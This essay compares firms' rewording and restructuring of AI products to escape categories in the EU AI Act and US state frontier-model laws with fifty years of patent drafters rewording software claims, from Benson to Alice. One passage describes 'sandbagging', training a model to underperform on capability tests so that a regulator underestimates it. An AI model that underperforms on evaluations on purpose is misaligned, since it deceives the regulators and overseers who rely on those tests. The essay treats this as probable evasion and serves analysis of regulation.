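# How the description of an AI system can take it outside a legal definition: lessons from patent drafting

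## How a legal category can turn on description

Most laws on artificial intelligence apply only to systems that meet a definition, such as "high-risk system" in the European Union's AI Act or "frontier model" in the state laws of California and New York. The company that built a system usually supplies the description used to judge whether it meets the definition, so the company's choice of words can help decide whether the law applies. Patent lawyers know this problem well, because applicants have been rewording their software claims for about fifty years to pass the tests for what can be patented.

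Suppose a program reads four hundred applications for one job and puts them in order for a recruiter. Its vendor could say that it ranks applicants by how well they suit the job, or that it organises application files so that the recruiter gets through them faster. The first description fits a worked example in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which places a tool that evaluates candidates inside the AI Act's high-risk definition because its recommendations affect which candidates an employer sees. The second uses the language of the exceptions. BRCC's *When does AI become “high-risk”?*, a summary for companies, lists organising information, summarising documents and detecting duplicates among the functions that may fall outside the definition. The same summary warns that calling a system "assistive" does not exempt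 it automatically, so the second description may well fail if an authority examines the program. But the vendor is the first to decide whether the Act's duties apply, and an authority may never review that decision.

Legislators can hardly avoid drawing a line of this kind. When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it expected 5% to 15% of AI systems to be high-risk, according to *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021) by CEPS, the Brussels think tank that had led the cost study for the proposal. The proposal covered particular uses rather than whole industries. In education, for example, it covered systems that assess students or determine who gets access to a course. High-risk systems carry duties of risk management, data governance, human oversight, technical documentation and monitoring, according to Gowling WLG's *EU AI Act Commission publishes draft guidelines on identifying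 high-risk AI systems*. A nearly identical product just outside the line carries none of these duties, so a firm can avoid them by moving its product across.

### Relabelling, restructuring and redesign

The vendor of the hiring program could try to avoid high-risk status under the AI Act by relabelling, which means changing the program's description but not its code. For example, the vendor could replace "rank" with "organise" in the brochure, the instructions and the contract. This might work because high-risk status depends partly on intended purpose, the use that the provider specifies in such documents.

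Restructuring means splitting a system, a task or a legal role between parts, people or companies. The vendor might sell only the component that extracts facts from CVs and leave each employer to add a scoring formula. Or it might run the ranking on servers outside the EU and have a person there read the output and pass on a recommendation. Relabelling and restructuring are both forms of recharacterisation, in which the product moves to a different legal category but still does much the same thing.

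Redesign is a technical change that takes the system outside the definition. If the vendor removes the ordering and keeps only the detection of duplicate applications, recruiters have a different and probably less risky product, and the law has arguably achieved its purpose. But a redesign can be so slight that it is hard to tell from recharacterisation.

None of these moves requires a lie, whereas unlawful evasion typically involves a false statement or a concealed fact. A vendor that tells an inspector its program produces no ranking, when it does, has evaded the Act, regardless of how its brochure describes the program. Volkswagen did something similar with software that cut its diesel cars' emissions only during official tests, and it pleaded guilty to US criminal charges in 2017.

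### Patents

A patent lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling an invention, normally for up to twenty years from the application. Its specification describes the invention in enough detail for a skilled reader to build it. The claims are numbered sentences that define what the owner may stop others from doing. An examiner, an official at the patent office, checks the claims against the law and earlier technology, then allows or rejects them. After a rejection, the applicant can rewrite the claims and argue again without changing the invention.

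One requirement for a patent is the subject-matter test, which decides whether something is the kind of thing that can be patented, before its novelty or inventiveness is considered. Abstract ideas fail this test in the United States, and computer programs "as such" fail it in Europe. Both rules are hard to apply to software because the same program can be accurately described as a series of calculations, a method of running a factory, a computer set up in a certain way, or a disk that holds instructions. A patent claim to the calculations may fail even though a claim to the computer would succeed.

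The wording of a patent's claims still matters after the patent is granted. *Perverse Innovation* (Burk, 2015) describes how competitors "invent around" a patent by developing substitutes that fall outside the text of its claims. The US appeal court for patents has praised this as a benefit of the system, since it can produce new technology. Under the doctrine of equivalents, however, a product still infringes if it merely swaps one element of a claim for a known substitute. Applicants who reword a claim to satisfy an examiner are a closer parallel to the vendor with two brochures than these competitors are, because they mostly change the description rather than the product. Unlike the vendor, though, applicants want to get into a legal category rather than stay out of one.

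### The AI laws

The EU AI Act sorts AI systems into tiers by risk. It bans a short list of practices, and the next tier is high-risk systems. Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) describes two ways a system can be high-risk. It can be a safety component of a product that already needs third-party checks under EU law, such as a lift or a toy, or it can have a purpose on the Act's own list, such as employment decisions or credit scoring. Some other systems, including chatbots, have only disclosure duties, and most have no specific duties. Separate rules cover general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and go into many products, with extra duties for models that pose "systemic risk". The Act also assigns duties by role. The provider, which develops a system and markets it under its own name, has most of the duties, and the deployer, which uses the system, has fewer.

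California enacted its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act in September 2025, and New York enacted its RAISE Act that December. Both laws concern frontier models, which are general-purpose models whose training took more than a set amount of computation, usually 10^26 arithmetic operations. The laws require the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. What a developer says its model is for makes little difference under these laws, but somebody still has to decide which operations count as training and which model they belong to.

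### Avoision

*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) gives the fullest account of how firms might escape the categories in the EU's AI Act. The three computer scientists search the Act for holes as a security tester would search software. They call exploiting these holes "avoision", the legal scholar Leo Katz's term for conduct between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. To count, conduct must comply with the letter of the Act, run contrary to its intent in some way, and make economic sense for the firm.

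It can be hard to establish whether a product complies with the letter of a rule, as the paper's own example from the car industry shows. Chrysler built the PT Cruiser, a small car in retro style, on the platform of its Neon saloon. US rules at the time required a maker's cars to average 27.5 miles per gallon and its light trucks only 20.7. The PT Cruiser managed 27, which would have lowered Chrysler's car average slightly but raised its truck average considerably. CBS News' *Cars, Trucks And Cheating* reported that regulators accepted it as a truck because it had a flat rear floor and removable back seats. The Environmental Protection Agency still treated it as a car under pollution rules, so the government knowingly classified the same vehicle in two ways. Yew and colleagues instead attribute the truck classification to the distance between the wheels and say that Chrysler escaped the agency's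 rules, but a company spokesman, in a 2002 report quoted by The Autopian, gave the fuel-economy standard as the "primary advantage". WardsAuto's *CAFE Changes Stir Debate* reports that the fuel-economy regulator eventually rewrote the definition so that a vehicle of that design would no longer count as a truck.

In the same example, Yew and colleagues say that Chrysler imported the vehicles as passenger cars and then tore out the seats to turn them back into trucks. Court records document that practice at Ford. From 2009, Ford shipped Transit Connect vans from Turkey with a rear row of seats, paid the 2.5% duty on passenger vehicles instead of the 25% duty on cargo vehicles, and removed the seats before the vans left the port. Ford had stripped the headrests from those seats and used cheaper fabric to cover the seats. Because it built each van to order, it knew that the seats would never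 be used.

Two courts disagreed about whether this was allowed. The trade court looked at the van as it arrived, found a passenger vehicle, and called the practice legitimate "tariff engineering". The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit's *Ford Motor Company v. United States* (2019) reversed that ruling. The tariff covered vehicles "principally designed for the transport of persons", and the appeal court held that those words made intended use relevant, so it could consider Ford's reasons for the design and its marketing of the van for cargo. For several years, competent lawyers could not say how the van should be classified, and the answer depended on the wording of the definition. Ford later agreed to pay $365 million to settle customs penalty claims, which were allegations with no finding of liability, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Ford Motor Company Agrees to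 Pay $365M*.

A law's intent can be just as disputable. The paper takes another precedent, about seeds, from Burk. EU rules on genetically modified crops strictly regulate plants altered with recombinant DNA. Seed companies have also produced herbicide-tolerant varieties by exposing seeds to radiation or chemicals, which change the genes at random, and these varieties are almost unregulated. Burk thinks they might, if anything, deserve more concern, and growers have had to withdraw some of them because of raised levels of natural toxins. But breeders had used radiation for decades before the EU wrote its rules, and the EU's directive exempts mutagenesis by name. Legislators therefore drew the definition narrowly on purpose, at least in part, so the example is poor evidence that firms defeated their intent.

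The financial incentive for avoision of the AI Act depends partly on the cost of compliance. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that compliance can cost up to €400,000 for some systems, or add up to 17% to development costs. They also cite fines of up to €35 million or 7% of global revenue, which give companies a strong reason to respect the letter of the Act while escaping its burden. Those maximum fines apply to the banned practices, while fines for breaching the high-risk duties are capped at €15 million or 3%. The 17% figure comes from a CEPS article that criticized others for applying it to all AI spending. CEPS applies it only to high-risk systems at firms that don't already meet any of the requirements. The article also disputed a €400,000 figure in circulation at the time, estimating instead that a quality management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up from nothing, plus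 €71,400 a year to maintain.

Those numbers date from the 2021 proposal, and later ones come from groups that have taken a position on the rules. According to Digital Watch's *DIGITALEUROPE urges changes to EU AI Act rules for industry*, the trade association DIGITALEUROPE puts the initial cost at €320,000 to €600,000 for a company of about fifty people. The relative burden looks much smaller for developers of large models. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023), a memo that argued for stricter rules, estimated it at 0.07% to 1.34% of the total investment in a model. A small vendor of hiring software therefore has a financial motive to stay outside the high-risk category, while a frontier developer would need another motive, perhaps avoiding delay or disclosure.

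Yew and colleagues sort their predictions into three tiers, according to how much of the Act a firm escapes.

| Tier | What the firm escapes | Examples of predicted moves |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The whole Act | Put a human or a layer of ordinary software between the AI and its effects; keep the AI outside the EU and send in only the result |
| Exemptions | All or some of the duties | Present commercial work as scientific research; release a model as "open source" while withholding important parts |
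| Categories | The heavier duties | Present an education product as a general-purpose model; pick benchmarks on which a model looks weak; specify a narrow purpose so that a customer who goes beyond it becomes the provider |

Relabelling, restructuring and redesign cut across these tiers. A company that calls its product development "research" to reach an exemption is relabelling, and one that routes its output through a person abroad to leave the Act's scope is restructuring. One of the predictions, "sandbagging", fits the paper's criteria badly. It means training a model to underperform on the tests that would reveal its capabilities, and Yew and colleagues liken it to Volkswagen's test-detecting software, which was illegal. Doing this to mislead a regulator would probably be evasion.

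Yew and colleagues acknowledge the larger weakness themselves, which is that there was "(so far) little documentation of avoision in the wild" under the Act. No court had interpreted the Act either, and they accept that some of their strategies might prove implausible once one did. They instead give examples of how companies have acted under related laws. Google, for instance, argued that an Illinois law on biometric data did not apply to it because the processing took place on remote servers. The court declined to dismiss the case, pointing out that the photographs were of Illinois residents and had come from an Illinois internet address.

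There are few documented cases of avoision involving high-risk systems because the duties for the listed uses, such as hiring, do not apply yet. They were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains. The shortage of cases is therefore very weak evidence of how vendors of hiring software will behave once the duties apply. Evidence could come sooner from developers of general-purpose models, whose duties under the Act have applied since August 2025.

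## American software patents before 2014

US patent law covers four kinds of invention: processes, machines, manufactures (made articles) and compositions of matter. Software can fit any of the first three. For example, a disk with a program on it counts as a manufacture.

Take a shop that marks down slow-selling stock with the formula P = L(1 − 0.05w), where L is the list price and w is the number of weeks, up to ten, that an item has gone unsold. A coat listed at $80 would cost $64 after four weeks. A patent lawyer could write the formula as any of these claims:

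- A method of pricing an item, comprising: reading its list price L and the number of weeks w it has gone unsold; calculating P = L(1 − 0.05w); and setting the price at P.
- A system for pricing an item, comprising: a memory that holds L and w; a processor programmed to calculate P = L(1 − 0.05w); and a display that shows P.
- A computer-readable medium holding instructions that cause a processor to read L and w, calculate P = L(1 − 0.05w), and output P.

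A shop that ran the program from its own disk would infringe all three. No court ruled on this formula, but decisions on similar claims give a fair idea of whether each form would have passed the subject-matter test.

| Form of claim | 1980 | 1999 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| System | Probably fail | Pass | Probably fail |
| Storage medium | Probably fail | Pass | Fail |

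Even if the claims passed the eligibility test, an examiner would probably have rejected them as obvious in any year, because shops marked down old stock long before they had computers.

### Benson and Flook

Applicants were rewording software claims before the Supreme Court had heard a software case. In 1966 a presidential commission reported that the Patent Office was rejecting direct claims to programs, and that applicants were trying to avoid rejection by claiming a process or a specially programmed machine instead. The commission wrote that such attempts "should not be permitted", in a passage the Supreme Court later quoted in *Gottschalk v. Benson* (1972). The commission also recommended that the law exclude programs altogether, but Congress never did this.

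In 1969 the Court of Customs and Patent Appeals, which then heard appeals from the Patent Office, decided that a computer with a new program was physically different from the same computer without it. Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Diamond v. Diehr* (1981), pointed out that an applicant could therefore get protection for a new program by claiming the computer.

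*Benson* concerned a method of converting binary-coded decimal numbers into ordinary binary. Binary-coded decimal gives each decimal digit its own group of four bits, so 53 is 0101 0011, whereas in ordinary binary it is 110101. Gary Benson and Arthur Tabbot's claim 13 described the steps as a "data processing method" and included no hardware. Claim 8 covered a similar conversion, but with the signals stored and moved about in a "reentrant shift register", a type of memory circuit. The lower court had allowed both claims. Digital Law Online explains that the court thought claim 8 didn't cover mental arithmetic because it required the register.

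The Supreme Court rejected both claims. It reasoned that the formula had no substantial practical use except on a digital computer, so a patent would "wholly pre-empt" it and in practice be a patent on the algorithm. The Court did not explain why the register in claim 8 made no difference, and even described the claims as not limited to any particular apparatus. Patently-O's *In re Bilski and Gottschalk v. Benson* (2008) repeats another blog's joke that the inventors should have claimed a method for operating a shift register and then expressed surprise that it also converted numbers, which would have relabelled the method without changing it.

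The Court said it was not ruling out every patent on a program. It also called the transformation of an article "to a different state or thing" the "clue" to whether a process without particular machines could be patented. Applicants had two obvious ways around the decision. They could claim a machine or confine the claim to one use of the algorithm, leaving its other uses free. The lower court accepted both. In 1974 it allowed a claim to a record-keeping machine system, reasoning that *Benson* was about processes. Judge Giles Rich dissented, objecting that patentability would then depend on the form in which an applicant claimed the program.

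Dale Flook had confined his claim to one use. Chemical plants sound an alarm when a reading such as temperature passes a set limit, and operators need to adjust that limit while conditions are changing, for example at start-up. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Parker v. Flook* (1978), the claimed method updated the limit with a weighted average:

new base = (1 − F) × old base + F × current reading

The new limit is the new base plus a safety margin. With an old base of 400 degrees, a reading of 425 and a weight F of 0.8, the new base is (0.2 × 400) + (0.8 × 425) = 420. A margin of 50 gives a limit of 470. Flook claimed the method only for the catalytic conversion of hydrocarbons, and its last step was to adjust the alarm limit to the new figure. He argued that *Benson* did not apply because other industries could still use the formula.

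Stevens, writing for a six-to-three majority, agreed that Flook's claim would not wholly pre-empt the formula but still rejected the claim. He wrote that accepting any claim that applied a principle in some specific way would make patentability "depend simply on the draftsman's art". A competent drafter could add a final step to almost any formula, he argued, and mentioning surveying at the end of an application would not have made Pythagoras' theorem patentable. His test was to treat the formula as though it were already known and then look for another inventive concept. Flook's claim had none, since chemical plants already monitored temperatures, updated alarm limits and used computers to do it. Justice Potter Stewart objected in dissent that this brought novelty into a test that was supposed to come before it. He supposed that thousands of patented processes contained a step that could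 not have been patented by itself.

In 1980, the pricing method would have failed, because setting a price at P is the same kind of final step as setting an alarm limit at 470. The system claim looked stronger, because the lower court had accepted machine claims after *Benson*. But two of that court's decisions, later reviewed in the Federal Circuit's *In re Alappat* (1994), suggest that it had since become more suspicious of such claims. In 1978 it said that *Benson* applied to machines as well as processes "because the form of the claim is often an exercise in drafting". In 1979 it refused a patent on a way of deciding how salesmen should handle their customers, although the applicant had written the claims as machine claims. A pricing system looks very similar. As for the storage medium, the Patent Office was still rejecting claims to programs on disks in 1994.

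### Diehr and the rubber press

The Supreme Court reached the opposite result in *Diehr* on facts close to those in *Flook*. Manufacturers cure synthetic rubber by heating it in a mould, and the right time depends on the temperature, which drops by an unpredictable amount whenever the press is open for loading. They had been estimating a safe time and sometimes overcured or undercured the rubber. Diehr and Lutton continuously measured the temperature in the closed mould and fed it to a computer, which kept recalculating the cure time v from the Arrhenius equation, ln v = CZ + x, in which Z is the temperature, C depends on the batch of rubber and x depends on the shape of the mould. When the elapsed time matched the calculated time, the computer opened the press.

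The examiner saw this as a claim to a computer program, but five justices saw it as a process for curing rubber. Justice William Rehnquist wrote that a court must consider the claim as a whole, including its familiar steps, and that the claimed process turned raw rubber into a finished article. The applicants sought control over the equation only in combination with all their other steps. Rehnquist kept the warning from *Flook* that limiting a formula to one technological field, or adding some "insignificant postsolution activity", would not make it patentable, because otherwise "a competent draftsman" could evade the limits on patents. The majority consisted of the three dissenters in *Flook* and two justices who had voted to reject Flook's claim.

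Stevens was now in dissent. He pointed out that the thermometer, the timer and the automatic opening of the press were not new, which left only the calculation. He thought the most significant difference between the two inventions was how their claims were drafted. As evidence, he reprinted a version of Diehr's claim that two commentators, Blumenthal and Riter, had rewritten in Flook's format. It began "An improved method of calculating the cure time" and ended with the computer sending output signals. Stevens agreed with them that even the lower court would probably have rejected it.

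The exercise shows how much depended on wording, but the rewording also changed the claim's scope a little. The rewritten claim has no step of opening the press, so unlike Diehr's, it would cover somebody who calculated the cure time and did nothing with it. Few manufacturers would want to calculate the time without opening the press, though, so the two claims differ less in practice than in law.

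Diehr's claim 11 gave later drafters a model. It is a method of "manufacturing precision molded articles" with ten steps, from heating the mould to taking out the rubber, and only two of them are calculation or comparison. An applicant whose software controlled a factory could follow this pattern by describing the factory, but an applicant with a pricing formula had no physical process to describe.

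### Machines, disks and share prices

The Federal Circuit replaced the Court of Customs and Patent Appeals in 1982, and its 1994 decision in *Alappat* made machine claims much more useful to software applicants. The case concerned digital oscilloscopes, which show a steep wave as a jagged line because their screens have a limited number of pixels. Kuriappan Alappat and two colleagues smoothed the line by setting each pixel's brightness according to its distance from the true path of the wave. In their example, a pixel 2/7 of the way from full brightness to none gets 5/7 of the maximum level of 15, which rounds to 11.

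Their claim 15 was for a "rasterizer" with four parts, each described only as a "means for" doing something, such as "means for determining the vertical distance". The Patent Office argued that this wording covered any device that performed the function, and that the claim was therefore really for a mathematical method presented as a machine. A panel of three officials had first sided with Alappat, but the Commissioner then added himself and four other senior officials to the panel, and they outvoted the original three.

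Judge Rich, who had dissented in 1974, wrote the opinion reversing them. He wrote that under the patent statute, "means for" covers only the structures described in the specification and their equivalents. Alappat's specification described particular circuits and a memory chip, so the claim was for a machine. Alappat admitted that the claim would also cover an ordinary computer with the right program, but Rich held that this did not make the claim unpatentable, because programming turns a general-purpose computer into a special-purpose one. He concluded that the rasterizer was a machine that produced "a useful, concrete, and tangible result", not an abstract idea. After this, an applicant could claim a computer programmed to carry out the steps and cite Rich's opinion to show that it was a new machine.

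Claims to a program on a disk became accepted without a court ruling on them. In August 1994 the Patent Office's appeal board rejected Beauregard's claims of this kind under the printed matter doctrine, which bars a patent on an ordinary object whose only novelty is the text on it. While his appeal to the Federal Circuit was pending, the Commissioner conceded that programs "embodied in a tangible medium, such as floppy diskettes" were patentable subject matter. The court sent the case back in a short order, *In re Beauregard* (1995), because the two sides no longer disagreed. As Harness IP's *Regarding Beauregarding* points out, the court never approved this way of claiming software, but lawyers still call it a Beauregard claim. In 2007 the court refused claims to a signal, and drafters began describing their storage media as "non-transitory" to exclude signals.

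State Street Bank v. Signature Financial Group (1998) applied the same test to financial calculations. Signature's patent covered a computer system for managing a group of mutual funds that pooled their investments. The system calculated a final share price from dollar amounts, and the Federal Circuit held that this price was a useful, concrete and tangible result. Drafters could now describe a business calculation as a data processing system and present the number it produced as the required result. In AT&T v. Excel (1999), the court applied the same reasoning to a method of adding a field to telephone records to show which long-distance company the recipient of a call used. It said that the scope of patentable subject matter was the same whatever the form of the claim.

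All three pricing claims would have passed in 1999. A sale price of $64 is at least as concrete as a share price, AT&T v. Excel had applied the same test to methods as to machines, and the Patent Office had stopped objecting to claims to disks. The form of a claim had stopped mattering for the subject-matter test only because the test had become so easy to pass.

### Bilski and CyberSource

Bernard Bilski and Rand Warsaw claimed a method of hedging risk in commodities trading that did not require a computer. In 2008 the full Federal Circuit used their case to replace the "useful, concrete, and tangible result" test for processes with the machine-or-transformation test. As the Federal Circuit's *CyberSource v. Retail Decisions* (2011) summarises it, a process qualified only if it was "tied to a particular machine or apparatus" or transformed "a particular article into a different state or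 thing". The machine also had to "impose meaningful limits" on the claim. The hedging method failed the test because it was not tied to a machine and did not transform an article.

Claim 8 in *Benson* posed a problem for this test because it included a machine and had still failed. According to Patently-O, the court reasoned that the hardware limits were "not actually limiting" because the algorithm had no use away from a computer, so tying it to a computer left the public no practical use of it. Under this reading, a claim that includes a machine must also leave other people some practical way of using the idea.

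The Supreme Court upheld the rejection of Bilski's claim in 2010 but refused to make machine-or-transformation the only test. It called the test "a useful and important clue" and declined to define a patentable process any further.

Drafters now had good reason to write hardware into their method claims. The law firm Venable, drawing on Patent Office rulings from earlier in 2008, was already advising that claims to a method, system or storage medium needed an apparatus such as a computer or processor. But merely mentioning a computer was not always enough. Within a month of the 2008 decision, readers of Patently-O were arguing about Ex parte Halligan, in which the appeal board refused claims to "a programmed computer method" because it thought those words added only a general-purpose computer, programmed in some unspecified way.

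In 2011 the Federal Circuit dealt with the same problem for a method and a disk in the same case. CyberSource owned a patent on detecting credit card fraud in online sales. The method in claim 3 was to find other purchases made from the same internet address, build a "map" of the card numbers used, and use the map to decide whether the purchase was valid. CyberSource conceded that the map could be a simple list, and the sample in its brief had four entries. The court concluded that a person could do all of this with pen and paper. It quoted the company's chief executive, who had said that before the software existed "we could see just by looking" that most orders were fraudulent. The court held that the method was a mental process and therefore an abstract idea.

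Claim 2 was for a computer-readable medium with instructions for the same process. The trial court had held that "simply appending" such a medium to an unpatentable method did not make it patentable, and the appeal court affirmed. According to the National Law Review's *Underlying Invention and Not Category Literally Invoked by Claim Determines Subject Matter* (2011), eligibility under this ruling depends on the underlying invention, regardless of the category the claim invokes. Claim 2 also required the program to weight several factors and give the merchant a measure of the risk, but these additions did not change the result.

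The pricing method would have failed in 2011 for the same reason, since a shop assistant can work out on paper that the coat now costs $64, and the disk claim would have failed too. The outcome for the system claim is harder to predict, because CyberSource's case involved no machine claim and *Alappat* was still a precedent. A judge who looked at the underlying invention would probably have rejected the system claim, but judges kept disagreeing about such claims until the Supreme Court decided *Alice* in 2014.

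### The case for the drafters

Patent lawyers had good reason to claim one invention in several forms, because the form of a claim affects who is liable. People infringe a method claim by carrying out the method. A company that sells a program on disks may never do that itself, so the owner of a method patent would have to sue the company's customers or prove that the company knowingly helped them infringe. A claim to the disk covers the seller directly. An applicant could therefore want all three forms even if each were certain to pass.

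Adding limits to a claim also narrows the rights it gives. Diehr could not stop anyone from using the Arrhenius equation for other purposes, and Alappat got no rights over brightness formulas in general. Flook had also given up some rights, and the justices disagreed largely about whether such a concession should count in the applicant's favor. Stevens's approach in *Flook* is harder for a clever drafter to get around, because it sets aside the familiar steps and looks at what the inventor discovered. Rehnquist replied in *Diehr* that this approach would rule out too much, because every invention rests on some principle of nature, and if a court assumes that the principle was already known, the rest will usually look obvious. This seems right, although Stevens could answer that a drafter can always find a few familiar steps to add.

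Some of the software was also plainly an invention in the ordinary sense. Diehr's process addressed a problem in rubber factories, and Alappat's invention made a picture clearer. It could be built from known circuits or run as a program on an ordinary computer. If only the circuits qualified, the patent would depend on whether the engineer had used hardware or code, which is also a distinction of form. A software trade association made a broader economic argument in *Flook*, telling the Supreme Court that a small software company's survival could depend on a patent. Stevens was not persuaded, and cited commentators who had noted that the industry was growing quickly without patents.

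The law was also very hard to predict. Stevens complained in 1981 that the decisions gave "a conscientious patent lawyer" no rule for telling which programs would qualify. The answer to whether the same pricing formula would qualify changed twice in about thirty years. A lawyer who filed three kinds of claim was therefore mostly taking sensible precautions.

None of this much helps a claim in which only the wording has changed. CyberSource's disk gave the public almost nothing that its method did not, and the same is true of the pricing system. A useful test is to ask what a competitor may still do after the rewording. Under the system claim, a shopkeeper could still mark down coats with a pencil, but a chain that reprices fifty thousand items every night could not realistically use the formula. This test is close to the Federal Circuit's explanation of *Benson*. Its weakness is that somebody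 has to judge which uses are practical, including uses nobody has thought of yet. Stevens also doubted the principle behind it. In a footnote to *Flook*, he wrote that it was "not entirely clear" why a claim should be any less patentable because its algorithm has only one practical use.

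## The Alice decision and how patent drafters responded

In *Alice Corp. v. CLS Bank* (2014), the Supreme Court ruled on a method, a system and a storage medium together. Alice's patents concerned settlement risk, the risk that one party to a financial exchange pays and the other does not. Its scheme used a computer as an intermediary, which copied each party's bank balance into a "shadow" record at the start of each day. The computer then adjusted the records as trades came in and refused any trade that a party's record could not cover. For example, a firm with $10 million in its record could agree to pay out $7 million, but the computer would then block a further payment of $5 million. At the end of the day, the computer instructed the banks to carry out the permitted trades.

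Alice claimed a method for exchanging obligations, a computer system acting as the intermediary, and a medium holding program code for the method, according to SCOTUSblog's *Alice Corporation Pty. Ltd. v. CLS Bank International*. In 2013, a majority of the ten Federal Circuit judges who heard the case rejected the method and medium claims, but the judges split five to five over the system claim. The Supreme Court later unanimously rejected all three.

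In *Alice*, the Supreme Court used a two-step test from its own 2012 decision on adjusting drug doses. Datzov and Rantanen (2025) explain in *Predictable Unpredictability* that a court first asks whether the claim is "directed to" an abstract idea, a law of nature or a natural phenomenon. If it is, the court examines the claim's other elements, separately and in combination, for an "inventive concept" that turns the idea into a patentable application. Generic technology and routine, conventional steps are not enough.

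Justice Clarence Thomas found at the first step that settling trades through an intermediary was a long-established commercial practice, citing a book from 1896 that described it. At the second step, he found that the method was not patentable because keeping accounts, adjusting balances and sending instructions were ordinary computer functions. Alice had conceded that the medium was patentable only if the method was. It defended the system by pointing to hardware such as a "communications controller" and a "data storage unit", but Thomas answered that nearly every computer has similar parts. He repeated the warning from *Flook* about letting patentability depend on "the draftsman's art". Three justices would have excluded business methods altogether.

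The shop's three pricing claims would now all fail, because marking down old stock is a familiar commercial practice and the memory, processor and display add only an ordinary computer.

The Court did not define an abstract idea, but it suggested that a claim might pass if it improved the computer itself or some other technology. In *Enfish v. Microsoft* (2016), the Federal Circuit allowed claims to a new way of organising a database, and found support in the specification's account of faster searches and lower memory use. This gave drafters a reason to describe technical benefits, but describing them was not always enough. *Eligible Subject Matter at the Patent Office* (Kesan and Wang, 2020) discusses a 2015 case in which the Federal Circuit rejected a claim about preventing data loss while someone browses a website, because the claim did not set out the technical solution concretely enough.

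### How examiners applied the decision

Most applicants encountered *Alice* in a first office action, the examiner's first written decision on an application. In *Adjusting to Alice*, Toole and Pairolero (2020), economists at the patent office, measured how often these decisions included a subject-matter rejection. They used about a million applications to compare 33 technology classes in which patents had been challenged in court as abstract ideas with 382 other classes. The 33 classes included financial data processing and computer graphics, but also lifts and drilling.

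They included only applications filed before *Alice*, because later applicants could have redrafted their claims in response to it. The first office action also comes before most of the negotiation between examiner and applicant. So any change in the affected classes relative to the others should mostly reflect what examiners did.

The share of first office actions with a subject-matter rejection rose from 21.1% before the decision to 28.3% after it in the affected classes, and from 5.4% to 6.2% in the other classes. After adjusting for the examiner, the technology, the month and some features of the claims, Toole and Pairolero estimated that *Alice* had raised the rate in the affected classes by 4.7 percentage points, or a little over a fifth of its earlier level. Their headline figure of a 31% increase is larger because it compares May 2014 with December 2015 instead of averaging over the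 whole period.

An application's wording was related to its chances even under this supposedly substance-based test. Toole and Pairolero scored how abstract each application's language was. In the affected classes, *Alice* raised the probability of rejection by an extra 1.7 percentage points for applications that were one standard deviation more abstract. An extra hundred words in an application's shortest independent claim (one that does not refer to another claim) was associated with a probability of rejection about 0.7 percentage points lower. Neither result shows that rewording would have saved an application, since people with more abstract ideas presumably write more abstract claims.

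Examiners' rejection rates also varied more after the decision. Toole and Pairolero calculated each examiner's rejection rate within a technology class over six months, then measured the variance between examiners. By the end of 2015, this variance had risen by 26% relative to the other classes. The raw averages correspond to a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points before *Alice* and 35 after it, though some of this spread is due to chance, since some examiners handled few applications.

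They treat this variance as a measure of uncertainty, but it can change even if examiners agree as much as before about which applications are worse. For example, if every examiner had issued 31% more rejections, the variance would have risen by 72%, because 1.31 squared is 1.72. If every examiner's rate had instead risen by the same number of percentage points, the variance would not have changed. The 26% rise is therefore weak evidence of how difficult examiners found the test.

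### How applicants responded

Kesan and Wang studied applicants as well as examiners. They used 4.48 million office actions from 2012 to 2016 and separated applications filed before *Alice* but examined afterwards from those filed after the decision. Both groups faced the new test, but only applicants in the later group could have written their original claims with it in mind.

The table shows the share of final decisions (allowances or rejections) that included a subject-matter rejection. Bioinformatics here means a narrow group of examining units that deal with computing and combinatorial chemistry in the life sciences.

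| Field | Decided before *Alice* | Filed before, decided after | Filed after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business methods | 8.5% | 45.4% | 14.1% |
| Bioinformatics | 17.9% | 72.4% | 72.8% |
| Software in general | 6.5% | 9.7% | 9.8% |

Kesan and Wang conclude that the average applicant for a business-method patent learned from *Alice*. Applicants in bioinformatics seem to have learned much less. Elsewhere in the article, the three bioinformatics figures are given as 31%, 75% and 68%, which show the same jump and only a small recovery. Perhaps it is easier to add technical detail to an online shopping system than to a calculation based on a natural relationship between genes and disease. But applicants in finance and e-commerce, whose inventions most resembled Alice's, also continued to struggle.

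The fall from 45.4% to 14.1% is weaker evidence of better drafting than it looks. Kesan and Wang count every application handled by Technology Center 3600 as a "business method", but that division of the patent office also examines vehicles and building construction. Only about 22% of its office actions in their data came from the finance and e-commerce units. Their data also end in December 2016, so anyone who applied after *Alice* had at most thirty months to get a final decision. If applications for trailers and door frames moved faster than applications for payment systems, the last column would contain fewer real business methods, and the rejection rate would fall even if nobody drafted differently.

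Kesan and Wang's regressions compare each field with applications for manufacturing devices, which rarely received subject-matter rejections. Relative to that group, the odds of such a rejection rose about fivefold for bioinformatics applications filed before *Alice* and nearly fourfold for those filed after it. They report these results as 83% and 79% increases in probability, which seems to misread the regression coefficients. They also acknowledge that they cannot prove the fields followed parallel trends before the decision, which this kind of comparison requires.

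Application figures give little reason to think that *Alice* kept many software applicants away, though some applicants may have decided not to apply. Monthly business-method applications fell by 8.6% after the decision and software applications by 9.9%, but applications in all fields fell by 10.6% in the same dataset. Both groups therefore slightly increased their share of the total.

IPWatchdog's *Changes in Patent Language to Ensure Eligibility Under Alice* examined the text of patents issued from 2010 to 2017. The average length of the first independent claim barely changed before the decision, going from 257 words in 2010 to 247 in 2014. It then grew by about 8.5% between 2015 and 2016 and by 16% between 2016 and 2017. The number of different words in the claim also rose, to about 19% above its earlier level, so the added length was not just repetition. Specifications averaged about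 12,400 words in 2010–2013 and over 14,700 in 2015–2017, although they had been getting longer for years.

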